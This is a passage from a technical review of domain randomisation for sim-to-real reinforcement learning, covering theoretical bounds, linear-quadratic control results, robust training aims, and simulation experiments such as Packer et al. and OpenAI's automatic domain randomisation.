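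Underestimating the variance is worse here than overestimating it. When the true variance is 1, the wide policy has an average loss of 0.82, against 0.50 for the narrow one. When the true variance is 9, the narrow policy loses 2.50 and the wide one 0.90. Widening the training distribution without limit moves k towards 1 and the loss towards 1 in every wind, so the loss from a wide prior is at most the variance of the sensor's error. The loss from a narrow prior has no ceiling because it grows with the square of the wind. A much worse sensor would raise the ceiling for a wide prior and make it less attractive.

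The width of the training distribution does not affect the memoryless policy, whose best action is the same for any distribution centred on zero because it cannot distinguish one wind from another. In tasks where the current observation carries some information about the context, as the tilt of a hovering drone does, the width can also affect a memoryless policy.

### More evidence, less influence from the prior

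If the drone takes n independent readings and averages them, the error variance falls to 1/n and the expected cost becomes

```
expected cost at wind w  =  ( w² + n · v² ) / ( n · v + 1 )²
```

At a wind of 4, which is extreme for the narrow policy, the two costs converge:

| Readings | Narrow training | Wide training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.25 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.215 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.0114 | 0.0100 |

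As the number of readings, n, grows, the error from the prior shrinks roughly as 1/n² and the error from the sensor only as 1/n, so eventually nearly all the error comes from the sensor. The choice of training distribution therefore matters most early in an episode and in tasks where early mistakes are permanent.

An important exception is a training distribution that excludes the true wind, because no evidence can then give that wind any probability. A normal distribution gives every wind some probability, however small. But if the designer draws the wind uniformly between −1 and 1, the estimate is an average of values in that range and can never leave it. At a wind of 4, the cost is therefore at least 9 after any number of readings.

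That figure is for a policy that reasons perfectly from its prior. A real neural network gets almost no readings near 4 during training, so training hardly constrains what it does there. It may happen to extrapolate sensibly and do better than 9, or it may do much worse.

### Ranges that miss the real world and ranges that are too wide

Chen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for simulators with a continuous range of worlds. Their fourth theorem needs a measure of distance between worlds. It also assumes that the trained policy's return changes smoothly near the real world, by at most L times the distance between two worlds. Write ν(ε) for the probability that training draws a world within distance ε of the real one. Then, for any sufficiently small ε:

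```
Gap(π_DR) = O(  D · √( d · H · log(H · N) ) / ν(ε)   +   L · ε  )
```

D is the diameter and H the horizon, as before, while d and N measure how varied the simulator's worlds are. The bound still grows roughly with the square root of H, but it now includes division by ν(ε).

The factor 1/ν(ε) arises in the same way as the factor M for a finite set of worlds, by comparison with a hand-designed policy that loses at most C in every world. Worlds near the real one make up a fraction ν(ε) of training. If the trained policy lost more than C/ν(ε) in all of them, its average loss would exceed that of the hand-designed policy. It must therefore lose at most C/ν(ε) in at least one nearby world, and by smoothness its loss in the real world is at most Lε higher.

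In the 2008 helicopter competition, the wind along each of two axes was uniform between −5 and 5 metres per second. If "near" means within half a metre per second on each axis, and the real wind is not close to the edge of the range, ν(ε) is 1/10 for one axis and 1/100 for both. Doubling both ranges reduces ν(ε) to 1/400, which makes the first term of the bound four times as large. With ten independent parameters that each have a one-in-ten chance of being near the true value, ν(ε) is one in ten billion. The designer may pick a larger ε to increase ν(ε), but this also increases Lε. For a single parameter, with the best choice of ε and everything else fixed, quadrupling the width of the range only doubles the bound.

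If the training range misses the real world, no training world is close to the real one, so ν(ε) is zero for small ε and the bound is infinite. The argument can still work if ε is large enough to reach the edge of the range and the return stays smooth that far out, but the theorem assumes that the simulator can produce the real world. If the real value is exactly on the edge, half of its neighbourhood lies outside the range, which doubles the first term of the bound.

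The guarantee fails without smoothness. Chen and colleagues construct a large family of worlds with a simple mathematical structure in which the trained policy's gap grows in proportion to the horizon.

In many tasks, a wide range is probably less harmful than the theorem suggests. In the wind example, raising v from 9 to 900 makes winds close to zero about ten times rarer in training, but the cost in still air rises only from 0.81 to just under 1. One rule for using the reading works tolerably in every wind, so training sacrifices little performance in still air to do better in gales. The bound must also hold for tasks where that sacrifice is large. It does not account for the possibility that a network of limited size may fail to learn good behaviour across a wide range.

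The lemma behind the theorem holds for any training distribution, not just a uniform one. A designer can therefore lower the bound without narrowing the range, by putting more probability on values of the hidden variables close to those in the real world. This requires some information about what the real values are.

### Fitting the distribution to logged data

One source of such information is a log of the real machine's behaviour. *Offline domain randomisation* fits the training distribution to the log before training starts, with no new trials on the machine. Each entry in the log holds a state, the action that followed and the next state. The usual method chooses a normal distribution over contexts, with mean and spread φ, that makes the N recorded transitions as probable as possible:

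```
maximise over φ:   (1/N) · Σ log [ average of P(s'_i | s_i, a_i, c) over c ~ p_φ ]
```

Theorists proved in 2025 that, under certain conditions, this method finds the true context as the log grows. The fitted mean approaches the real machine's parameters and the spread approaches zero. This happens because the expected value of the expression is largest when the simulator's predictions match the real distribution of next states, and only the true context, with no spread around it, produces this match.

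The conditions are demanding:

- The real machine must correspond to some setting of the simulator.
- No other distribution over contexts may give the same predictions on the states and actions in the log. A log of gentle hovering, for example, may contain almost nothing about drag at high speed.
- The entries must be independent draws, whereas successive moments of one flight depend on each other.
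- The possible parameter values must lie in a bounded set, and the simulator's probabilities must vary continuously, with an upper limit and a floor above zero. A weaker version of the last requirement allows very small probabilities if they are rare enough.

Under these conditions, the estimate converges in probability, meaning that the chance of an error larger than any fixed size goes to zero. If the logarithm of the predicted probability also changes smoothly with φ, at a bounded rate, the estimate converges with probability 1.

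The advantage over uniform sampling follows from the lemma of Chen and colleagues. Suppose the fitted distribution eventually puts at least a share α of its probability on the real world. The gap is then at most C/α, where uniform sampling over M worlds gives MC. With ten worlds and α at one half, the bound falls from 10C to 2C. Leaving out the factors for diameter and distinguishability, the full bounds compare as follows when M and H are large:

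| Candidate worlds | Uniform sampling | Distribution fitted to data |
|---|---|---|
| M distinguishable worlds | M³ · log(MH) | M² · log(MH) |
| Any M worlds | √( M³ · H · log(MH) ) | √( M · H · log(MH) ) |

Both columns are upper bounds, so a smaller value for one method does not prove that its policy performs better. The comparison is especially easy to overstate for a continuous range. The bound for uniform sampling becomes infinite as ε shrinks to zero, while the bound for fitted sampling stays finite, but ε does not have to be that small.

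A deeper limitation is that the guarantees apply once the log is large enough, without specifying how large. In the limit, the fitted distribution collapses onto the correct context, and the designer could train in that one simulated world without randomising anything. Randomisation is useful when the log is too short for this, but the fitted distribution can then become narrow while its mean is still wrong, which leaves the policy confident about the wrong context.

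A proposed remedy adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. In a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses and 20 recorded trajectories, the existing method DROPO gave estimates a total distance of 6.2 kilograms from the true masses, and a version with the bonus reduced this error to 1.4 kilograms. With 40 trajectories, DROPO's error fell to 3.4 kilograms, but the error with the bonus rose to 2.3. Nearly all of the error came from the heaviest part, which weighed 167 kilograms. This evidence is thin, and it concerns the estimated masses, not the returns of policies trained on them.

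If no setting of the simulator can reproduce the real machine, more data helps only up to a point. A further bound adds a penalty proportional to H²Δ, where Δ measures the distance between the fitted and real next-state probabilities. When physics is missing from the simulator, Δ never reaches zero. Rewards here are at most 1 per step, so the penalty as a share of the maximum return is proportional to HΔ, as in the simulation lemma.

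### Linear-quadratic control

Theorists can say more about how wide the distribution should be with limited data for a family of continuous problems called *linear-quadratic control*. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic in both. A drone that stays close to its hover point behaves approximately like this. The controller is memoryless because it multiplies the present state by a fixed matrix. The hidden context is the matrices that describe the dynamics.

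In one dimension, with x as the deviation from the hover point and u as the action:

```
x(next) = a · x + b · u + noise,      u = k · x

so each step multiplies the deviation by   a + b · k
```

The deviation stays bounded only if a + bk lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise it grows without limit and the long-run cost is infinite. A controller that fails to stabilise even one in a thousand training systems therefore has an infinite average cost, however well it controls the rest. For this reason, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, assume that a single controller can stabilise every system in the distribution.

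That assumption limits how wide the distribution can be. With b = 1, a single k can stabilise every value of a in a range only if the range is less than 2 wide. If a is 1.05 and the designer does not know whether b is 1 or −1, no single k works, because the two cases need k to have opposite signs. This is the continuous counterpart of a conflict state. A history-dependent controller could find the sign of b by giving the machine a small push and observing which way it moves.

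*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to design a controller from N experiments on the real system. All three first estimate the unknown parameters by least squares. *Certainty equivalence* treats the estimate as exact. *Robust control* takes a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true parameters, and minimises the largest shortfall in that region. *Domain randomisation* minimises the average cost over a distribution around the estimate.

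One of their examples shows why the uncertainty matters. The true a is 1.05, b is 1, and actions are heavily penalised, so the best controller uses as little force as it can. Suppose the estimate of a is 1.01, about 4 per cent too low. Certainty equivalence gives k = −0.0424, which would stabilise the estimated system, but in the real one the deviation grows by a factor of 1.0076 each step and doubles about every 90 steps. If the designer instead randomises a uniformly between 0.96 and 1.06, any controller with a finite average cost must use enough force to stabilise systems with a close to 1.06, so it also stabilises the real system.

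When the number of experiments, N, is large, the excess cost of all three methods falls in proportion to 1/N, but the constants differ. Fujinami and colleagues prove that domain randomisation matches certainty equivalence up to a constant factor, and that no method can achieve a better rate. Their bound for robust control is larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters, which is 18 in the three-dimensional system they test. They conjecture that the difference is real but have no lower bound to prove it.

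The result also depends on the width of the distribution. The bound for domain randomisation grows with the variance of the training distribution, so it is smallest at zero variance, which is certainty equivalence again. Fujinami and colleagues reject this choice because it gives no protection when data is scarce. They choose the widest distribution that keeps the optimal rate, a uniform distribution over the same region that robust control uses. The width of this region shrinks as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of experiments, N, halves the width.

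With little data, robust control has the strongest theoretical support because its guarantee can apply after far fewer experiments. The guarantee for domain randomisation needs even more data than the one for certainty equivalence. But in simulations of the three-dimensional system, across 500 random repetitions, domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed, and domain randomisation then improved faster than robust control. Domain randomisation also beat certainty equivalence with little data on a simulated pendulum, which is a nonlinear system.

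Fujinami and colleagues could not prove this advantage, because they could not rule out that a controller trained on a wide distribution does very badly near the true parameters and well elsewhere. The bounds of Chen and colleagues include M because of the same possibility. Fujinami and colleagues also assume that the real system is linear and that only its parameters are unknown. Their theory therefore does not cover robustness to physics that the simulator lacks, which they consider a key reason why randomisation succeeds in robotics.

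Finding the best controller for a given distribution is a separate problem from choosing the distribution. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) replaces the distribution with a finite sample of systems and proves that gradient descent reaches the controller with the lowest average cost over the sample. To find an initial controller that stabilises every sampled system, the method discounts future costs and then gradually removes the discount. With enough discounting, even an unstable system has a finite cost, so the algorithm has a gradient to follow.

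Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie use a different algorithm, which evaluates the current controller on every sampled system, solves for a controller that would improve the average, and moves only part of the way towards it so that no system becomes unstable. A small enough step always exists because the sample is finite and each stable system stays stable under small enough changes to the controller. The formula for the new controller gives more weight to systems whose state varies more widely under the current one. Fast convergence to the best controller requires a further assumption about the shape of the average cost, which holds for a single system but not necessarily for a mixture.

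### Average, worst case or regret

So far the policy has aimed for the best average. The payload example from the first section is useful for comparing this with other aims. The average returns of its three policies depend on how often the payload is heavy:

| Share of heavy payloads | Tuned to light loads | Compromise | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0 | 80.0 | 66.0 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
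| 53.5% | 50.9 | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| 60% | 45.2 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 26.0 | 38.0 |

Raising the share of heavy payloads from 50 to 54 per cent is enough to give the cautious policy a higher average return than the policy tuned to light loads. The averages barely differ at that point, so a designer who cares only about the average loses little by misjudging the share. But switching to the cautious policy raises the return with a heavy payload from 10 to 38. Maximising average return requires the designer to specify a probability for every context, and it sacrifices performance in contexts that are rare or where improvement would greatly reduce returns in others.

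Training for the worst-case return requires only a list or range of possible contexts, not their probabilities. It has the same effect as training for the average return against an opponent who picks the least favourable distribution. Here the opponent always chooses heavy payloads, so training selects the cautious policy, which gives up 32 points on every flight without a payload. The choice of range is critical, because if it includes a gale in which every drone crashes immediately, all policies have the same worst-case return and training has no basis for choosing between them.

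*Minimax regret* minimises the largest gap between the policy's return and the best possible return in the same context. A gale too strong for any policy does not affect the choice, because every policy's gap there is zero. Of the three policies, the compromise has the smallest maximum gap, at 20. An opponent trying to maximise the average gap would choose heavy payloads about 53 per cent of the time, at which point the compromise and the policy tuned to light loads have the same average gap. The designer can do slightly better by picking one of these two at random before each flight, choosing the compromise with probability 14/17. The expected gap is then 16.8 with either payload.

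Minimax regret requires knowing the best possible return in every context, which is seldom known. It also sacrifices average performance, though often less than maximising worst-case return does. And if the agent must make an irreversible choice before learning anything about the context, every policy has high regret in some context, and minimax regret does not reward improvement in the others.

In the wind example, the two robust aims coincide because an oracle policy has zero cost in any wind. If the wind can be anything between −4 and 4, the best fixed multiplier is 16/17, which has a cost of at most 0.94. Training for the average with v = 16 would produce the same multiplier. In still air, however, this multiplier has a cost of 0.89, compared with 0.25 for the narrow policy.

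Chen and colleagues also bound regret, but for a policy trained to do well on average, and the factor M or 1/ν(ε) comes from that mismatch. Training to minimise the largest regret avoids this factor. If some policy has regret of at most C in every world, the trained policy does too. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer In Continuous Domain With Partial Observations* proves a related result for linear-quadratic systems with incomplete sensor readings. It shows that robust adversarial training in simulation can produce a policy competitive with the best one for the real system.

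The robust control that Fujinami and colleagues analyse also minimises regret, whereas the classical version minimises the worst-case cost. They chose regret partly because it simplifies the proofs. However, their version requires an optimisation that is difficult even for linear systems. A designer can estimate the gradients of average cost by running the simulator, so minimising it is practical for large and nonlinear problems too.

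Some methods combine the aims. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) observes that robust methods for safe reinforcement learning are provably safe but hard to scale, while domain randomisation is more practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. Its algorithm randomises the simulator pessimistically and comes with a guarantee of safe transfer to the real system.

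## Simulation experiments on how widely the training conditions vary

According to theory, a wider training range is more likely to include the real conditions, but fewer training episodes then resemble them. Simulation experiments can measure this trade-off for a particular task, because the experimenter can change the range, hold everything else fixed and test the policy in any condition. The simplest experiments draw contexts from the same distribution throughout training and keep each context fixed for a whole episode. Curricula instead change the distribution during training, and the schedules of Mráz and Biedenkapp vary the context within an episode.

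### Early tests of plain training and specialised methods

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared six methods on six simulated tasks. Four were classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) or pushing a car up a hill (MountainCar). In the other two, simple robots called HalfCheetah and Hopper had to travel 20 metres. Each task had two or three variable physical parameters, which the policies did not receive. The default version of each task kept these parameters fixed, the random version drew each one uniformly from a range around its default value, and the extreme version drew it from bands on either side of that range. In the pendulum task, for example, the pendulum's length was 1 by default, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

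Two of the methods were standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. The other four combined one of these with a specialised scheme, either EPOpt or RL². EPOpt learns mainly from the tenth of training episodes with the lowest returns, to improve the policy in hard contexts. RL² uses a recurrent network whose memory is kept for two episodes in the same context, so that the policy can identify the context in the first episode and act on that knowledge in the second. Policies trained for 15,000 episodes, and Packer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times. The table gives the percentage of successful test episodes, averaged over the six tasks.

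| Method | Trained and tested on default | Trained and tested on random | Out-of-range score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, memoryless | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO, memoryless | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C, memoryless | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO, memoryless | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

Policies trained only on the default version usually did much worse in the random range, and worse still in the extreme one. Policies trained on the random range did fairly well within that range with no special mechanism, and Packer and colleagues took this as evidence that plain training on varied conditions is enough for reasonable performance within the training range. Benjamins and colleagues later ran a similar test of default-trained policies in their benchmark, CARL.

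The last column is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from policies trained only on the default version, so it is weak evidence of how far varied training helps beyond the range it covered. Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On CartPole, memoryless A2C scored 100, 100 and 94 per cent in the three columns, while on Hopper memoryless PPO scored 86, 40 and 10 per cent.

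The paper's main finding is that plain algorithms generalised better than the specialised schemes. EPOpt with PPO is an exception. It had the highest in-range score of all, but nearly all of its lead over plain PPO came from two tasks. EPOpt raised PPO's in-range success from 32 to 77 per cent on Pendulum and from 40 to 81 per cent on Hopper, and changed it by less than 5 points on each of the other four tasks. With A2C, EPOpt mostly failed to learn even the default task.

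RL²'s low scores are weak evidence against giving agents memory. PPO with a recurrent network but without RL² succeeded in only 27 per cent of default episodes, compared with 78 per cent for memoryless PPO, so part of the problem was the difficulty of training recurrent networks. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites later work in which agents with memory, trained on varied dynamics, generalise well to unseen dynamics.

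Videos of the trained robots suggest that a memoryless policy can benefit from variation by learning one cautious gait that works in many contexts, without having to identify the context. HalfCheetah robots trained on varied conditions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides than those trained on the default version. This made them slower, but they could recover after landing on their faces.

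In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) compared fixed and varied training conditions on five simulated tasks. They varied masses in all five, friction and gravity in the three walking or running tasks, and a constant horizontal wind in two of those three. The policies did not receive these values. One set of PPO policies trained at the default values. The other trained with new values for each training run of the simulator, drawn from a normal distribution around the defaults with a spread of 0.2. Each set had 12 policies, and each policy completed 20 test episodes per condition.

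On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, variation brought no clear benefit:

| Spread of test contexts | Fixed training | Varied training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (default values) | 3,725 | 3,418 |
| 0.2 (same as varied training) | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| 0.4 (twice as wide) | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Zhao and colleagues summed the returns over tests of increasing spread to get one score per task. By this measure, varied training significantly beat fixed training on four of the five tasks, all except Walker2d. They also tried modifications of PPO that need no variation in training: a smaller network, an entropy bonus (which rewards less predictable actions), and noise chosen by an adversary to disturb the policy's observations.

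| Task | Plain PPO | Varied training | Smaller network | Entropy bonus | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,114 | 2,233 | 2,316 | 3,272 | 1,086 |
| Hopper | 1,640 | 1,940 | 1,970 | 1,780 | 1,186 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,871 | 3,748 | 3,035 | 2,678 | 2,035 |
| Pendulum | 942 | 999 | 999 | 1,000 | 406 |
| Double pendulum | 7,014 | 8,174 | 8,032 | 7,437 | 6,667 |

Training in varied conditions scores highest on HalfCheetah and the double pendulum, but on most tasks a smaller network trained in fixed conditions scores close to it or slightly higher. Some of the benefit usually credited to variation may therefore come from reducing overfitting to one simulator. On Walker2d, the test score started to fall while the training return was still rising. These scores don't separate in-range from out-of-range performance, because they combine tests near the default with tests far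 from it, and a normal distribution has no cutoff.

### Widening the range step by step

*GzDRL* (2026) makes the same basic comparison with a narrow range, using a quadrotor that balances an inverted pendulum. The quadrotor's mass, inertia and motor response times were scaled independently by up to 10 per cent either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, the policy trained on varied values had an average return of 643, compared with 440 for the policy trained on fixed values. During training, the policy with varied values had the lower return, 398 compared with 428, so a designer who looked only at training returns would have picked the worse policy.

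*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, published in July 2026, tests five widths of training distribution on 18 simulated tasks and examines whether randomisation changes which learning algorithm transfers best. It compares PPO, which learns from fresh experience; SAC, which also reuses old experience; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. The narrowest setting keeps all parameters fixed. The other four multiply each parameter by a random factor, and the table shows three of their ranges.

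| Parameter | Narrow | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.80 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 |
| Damping | 0.70–1.50 | 0.50–2.00 | 0.30–3.00 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.50–2.00 |
| Motor strength | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 |
| Friction | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 |
| Link length | 0.95–1.05 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

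A second test uses the narrow range. Each test has ten episodes in each of 15 contexts, which are the same for every policy.

No algorithm had a consistent advantage. All three could benefit from randomisation, but how much depended on the task. SAC, for instance, gained a lot on two walking tasks. A clearer result was that wider ranges were not reliably better. In the near-default test, narrow randomisation often beat fixed training, but widening the range could undo the gain. In the shifted test, the broad and extensive ranges contained every test context, yet they did not consistently beat the narrower ones. On one task, spinning an object with a finger, policies trained on the narrow range did well in the shifted test even though every test context lay outside that range.

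Coverage was not enough, perhaps because the conditions of the shifted test were rare in training. If all five parameters vary independently, every parameter falls in the test's bands in about one training episode in 32 under the broad range, and about one in 520 under the extensive range. The policy therefore trains mostly on other conditions. This dilution makes the bound of Chen and colleagues grow with the width of the range. No episode under the narrow range has every parameter in the test's bands, so its good results imply that some policies tolerate moderate shifts that they never trained on.

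The study's transfer tests used only the best of several training runs for each setting, so a width that usually trains badly but succeeds once can look as good as one that trains reliably. Zhao and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. Across seven variants of PPO, a higher training return went with a lower score in shifted contexts on four of their five tasks. The study is still good evidence against "wider is always better", since one clear counterexample is enough, but it is weaker evidence about which width a designer should choose.

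### Training from one context

A designer with an accurate simulator for one context may be able to calculate what would have happened in nearby contexts. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, do this by linearising the dynamics, which means treating the effect of a small change in context as proportional to the size of the change. Their policy receives the context as an input, so their results do not show how well a policy performs when the context is hidden.

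Each recorded step contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′, all from the training context c₀. The method also needs the derivatives of the next state and the reward with respect to the context. It uses them to estimate the same step in a nearby context c:

```
next state  ≈  s' + (∂s'/∂c) · (c − c0)

reward      ≈  r + (∂r/∂c) · (c − c0) + (∂r/∂s') · (∂s'/∂c) · (c − c0)
```

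The learner then trains on the estimated step with c as the context input, without running the simulator at c. In a one-dimensional version of one of the test problems, the next state s′ is s + a + c and the reward is s′ · c. With s = 0, a = 1 and c₀ = 0.5, the next state is 1.5 and the reward is 0.75. At c = 0.7, the formula gives the correct next state of 1.7 but a reward of 1.15 instead of 1.19, an error of 0.04. At c = 0.9, which is twice as far from c₀, the error in the reward is four times as large, at 0.16.

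Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted long-run return also grows with the square of the distance from the training context. They call the underlying equation the *context-enhanced Bellman equation*; a Bellman equation relates the value of an action now to the value of what follows. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a smooth policy and heavy discounting of future rewards. If, for example, next states and actions both change at most as fast as the inputs that determine them, the discount factor must be below 0.5, meaning each step counts for less than half as much as the one before. Zhao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so the guarantee would not cover their policies.

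Chapman and colleagues trained ten policies per method, comparing training on the calculated data with training only at c₀ and with randomising the simulator in a small region around c₀. On a pendulum with variable gravity and a variable target, policies trained on the calculated data or with randomisation consistently outperformed those trained only at c₀. The calculated data gave much better results than randomisation for targets that required a torque above 0.6. On a running task with a variable target speed, policies trained with either of these two methods performed nearly as well at target speeds from 0 to 2 as at the training speed, but above 2.6 the policies trained only at c₀ did best.

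The comparison with training at c₀ probably overstates the method's advantage. The policy trained at c₀ also has a context input, but that input never changed during training, so the network could not learn how to use it. A new value at test time may disturb the policy even where ignoring the context would have worked. In the running tasks, the context changed the goal and not the physics, so those experiments did not test whether linearisation works when feet strike the ground and the dynamics change abruptly.

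### When training without noise does better

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found cases where agents did better in noisy games after training without noise than after training with the same noise. They named the effect after tennis players who learn the basics indoors before playing in the wind.

The researchers used 60 variants of small, purpose-built versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. To add noise, they listed the probability of each possible next state for every state of a game, added a random number to each probability, and rescaled the results to sum to one. They drew new noise before each game. With noise, a ghost that could normally move only to a neighbouring square could occasionally appear elsewhere. One agent trained in the original game and another in the noisy version, and both were tested in the noisy version. The agents were *tabular*,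 meaning that they stored a separate value for each state and action and used no neural network. Each trained for 1,000 games, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

In several variants of all three games, the agent trained without noise earned more in the noisy test than the agent trained with noise. The same result occurred with changes that a player would recognise, such as ghosts that teleport. In other variants, the agent trained with noise did better, so the effect does not always occur.

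Bono and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents explored. They measured the share of state-action combinations that only one of the two agents had tried during training. This share was larger, on average, in the games where training in noise did better. An agent trained without noise is at a disadvantage if the noise takes it to states it has never visited, but it has missed little if both agents explored much the same states.

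That can explain a tie, but not why training without noise gives better results. A likely reason is that noise slows learning. The agent has to estimate the value of each action from outcomes that vary more, and 1,000 games may be too few for this. An agent that learned perfectly from noisy training would have the best policy for the noisy test, so no other agent could get a higher average return there. The advantage of training without noise therefore comes from imperfect learning, and more training or a better algorithm might remove it.

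Bono and colleagues report positive correlations, 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong, between the mismatch in exploration and the lead of the agent trained without noise. As defined, these mean that a larger mismatch went with a larger lead, which contradicts their explanation and their own comparison of group averages. They may have reversed a sign. A short supplement finds the effect in Pac-Man with DQN, which uses a neural network, but none of the experiments involves a continuous physical system with an unknown mass or wind.

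Robot simulations show hints of both the indoor effect and its reverse. On Walker2d, Zhao and colleagues' fixed-training policies scored slightly higher than the varied-training ones even when the tests had the same spread as the varied training, although the difference was not clear. Packer and colleagues sometimes saw the reverse, with policies trained on random parameters beating default-trained ones in the default version. They suggest that variation can stabilise training enough for the algorithm to find a better policy.

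### Harder tasks and worse policies

A low score in a new condition can mean that the policy failed to generalise or that any policy would score badly there. The optimality gap, which is the difference between the policy's return and a specialist's return in the same condition, distinguishes the two. For example, a policy's return might fall from 90 to 50 when the payload doubles. If a specialist scores 52 with that payload, the policy has adapted almost perfectly, but if the specialist scores 88, the policy has failed to adapt.

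The same confusion can make a policy look better than it is. On MountainCar, memoryless A2C succeeded in 80 per cent of default episodes and 84 per cent of in-range episodes, and its out-of-range score was 90 per cent. Packer and colleagues mapped the returns and found that the extreme version contained many easy settings, in which a strong push takes the car up the hill in a few steps. On Pendulum, the same kind of policy did worse in the extreme version.

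Some conditions make a task impossible. In the pendulum problem of Chapman and colleagues, the target is the angle at which gravity balances a given torque. With a mass, length and torque of 1, no such angle exists if gravity is below 2, so a low score there would not measure generalisation.

Comparing policies on identical test contexts removes much of this problem, because every policy faces the same difficulty. The July 2026 study does this when it compares training widths within one test, but a drop from the near-default test to the shifted test could still come from harder conditions. Identical tests also don't help much when many contexts are impossible, since every policy fails in those and the averages move closer together. A policy trained specifically for each context gives a better reference. Packer and colleagues had a rough equivalent, since they also trained and tested policies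 in the extreme version, but their three summary scores leave that result out.

### What one or two varied parameters leave out

Many experiments vary only one or two parameters, which makes the results easy to interpret. A typical example is *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), which varies gravity and string length in a ball-in-cup task, and gravity and motor strength in a walking task. The agent trains on 100 sampled values of one parameter or 100 pairs of values for both. Some tests set one parameter inside its training range and the other outside.

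A real machine differs from its simulator in many ways at once. If each of ten independent parameters has a 95 per cent chance of falling within its training range, all ten do so only about 60 per cent of the time. The effects of these differences can also add up. A heavy payload and a weak battery both make a drone use more of its available thrust, so the drone may not have enough thrust to handle both, even if its policy copes with either one. An experiment that varies them one at a time cannot detect this problem.

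Another limitation is that the training and test conditions come from the same equations, and varying more parameters would not change that. If the simulator leaves out the airflow near a wall or the flexing of a robot's leg, so does every test in it. The July 2026 study therefore recommends testing policies in a second simulator and on real machines.

The experimenter also decides how much the test conditions differ from the training conditions. Packer and colleagues chose their ranges by hand so that a default-trained policy would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The drop in its success rate therefore partly results from that choice, and it does not measure how often a real robot would meet conditions this different.

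## Experiments in which an algorithm chooses the training conditions

When a person sets the range of conditions before training begins, a poor choice of width can cancel the benefit of varying them. An algorithm can instead adjust the training distribution as the policy learns, based on the policy's results. This may save training time, because the policy spends fewer episodes on contexts that are currently too easy or too hard. Such algorithms should be compared with uniform sampling, which requires no such adjustment, on test contexts that neither method selected.

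### Widening the range when the policy succeeds

OpenAI's *automatic domain randomisation*, the method behind *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), starts from a single simulated world, with its parameters calibrated to the real robot. Each parameter then gets its own range, which changes as follows:

1. Pick a parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw all the other parameters from their ranges.
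2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches in the episode.
3. After enough results for that end of the range, take the average. If it is above an upper threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards.

The remaining episodes draw every parameter from its current range and only supply training data. The designer still chooses the parameters, the thresholds and the step size, but not the final ranges.

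OpenAI first tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to a series of target orientations, up to 50 in a row. The table shows the average number of successes per trial, over 500 trials in simulation and ten on the robot.

| Training ranges | Training time | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, early in training | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
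| Automatic, midway | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, late | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, larger run | longer | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest run | longer | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The hand-set policy and the late automatic policy can be fairly compared because they differ only in their training distributions. They score about the same in simulation but very differently on the robot. The simulated test drew its contexts from the hand-set ranges, so it tested the hand-set policy within its training ranges and did not predict that policy's failure on the robot. By OpenAI's measure, the automatic ranges were on average at least 1.6 times as wide as the hand-set ranges.

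However, the hand-set ranges were out of date because OpenAI had changed both the robot and the simulator since choosing them. An older policy's average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0 on the new setup. The comparison therefore shows that the automatic method can replace months of manual retuning, but not that it beats well-tuned ranges. Each row reports one policy tested in ten robot trials. The first three automatic rows come from one run, so the policies trained on wider ranges also trained for longer.

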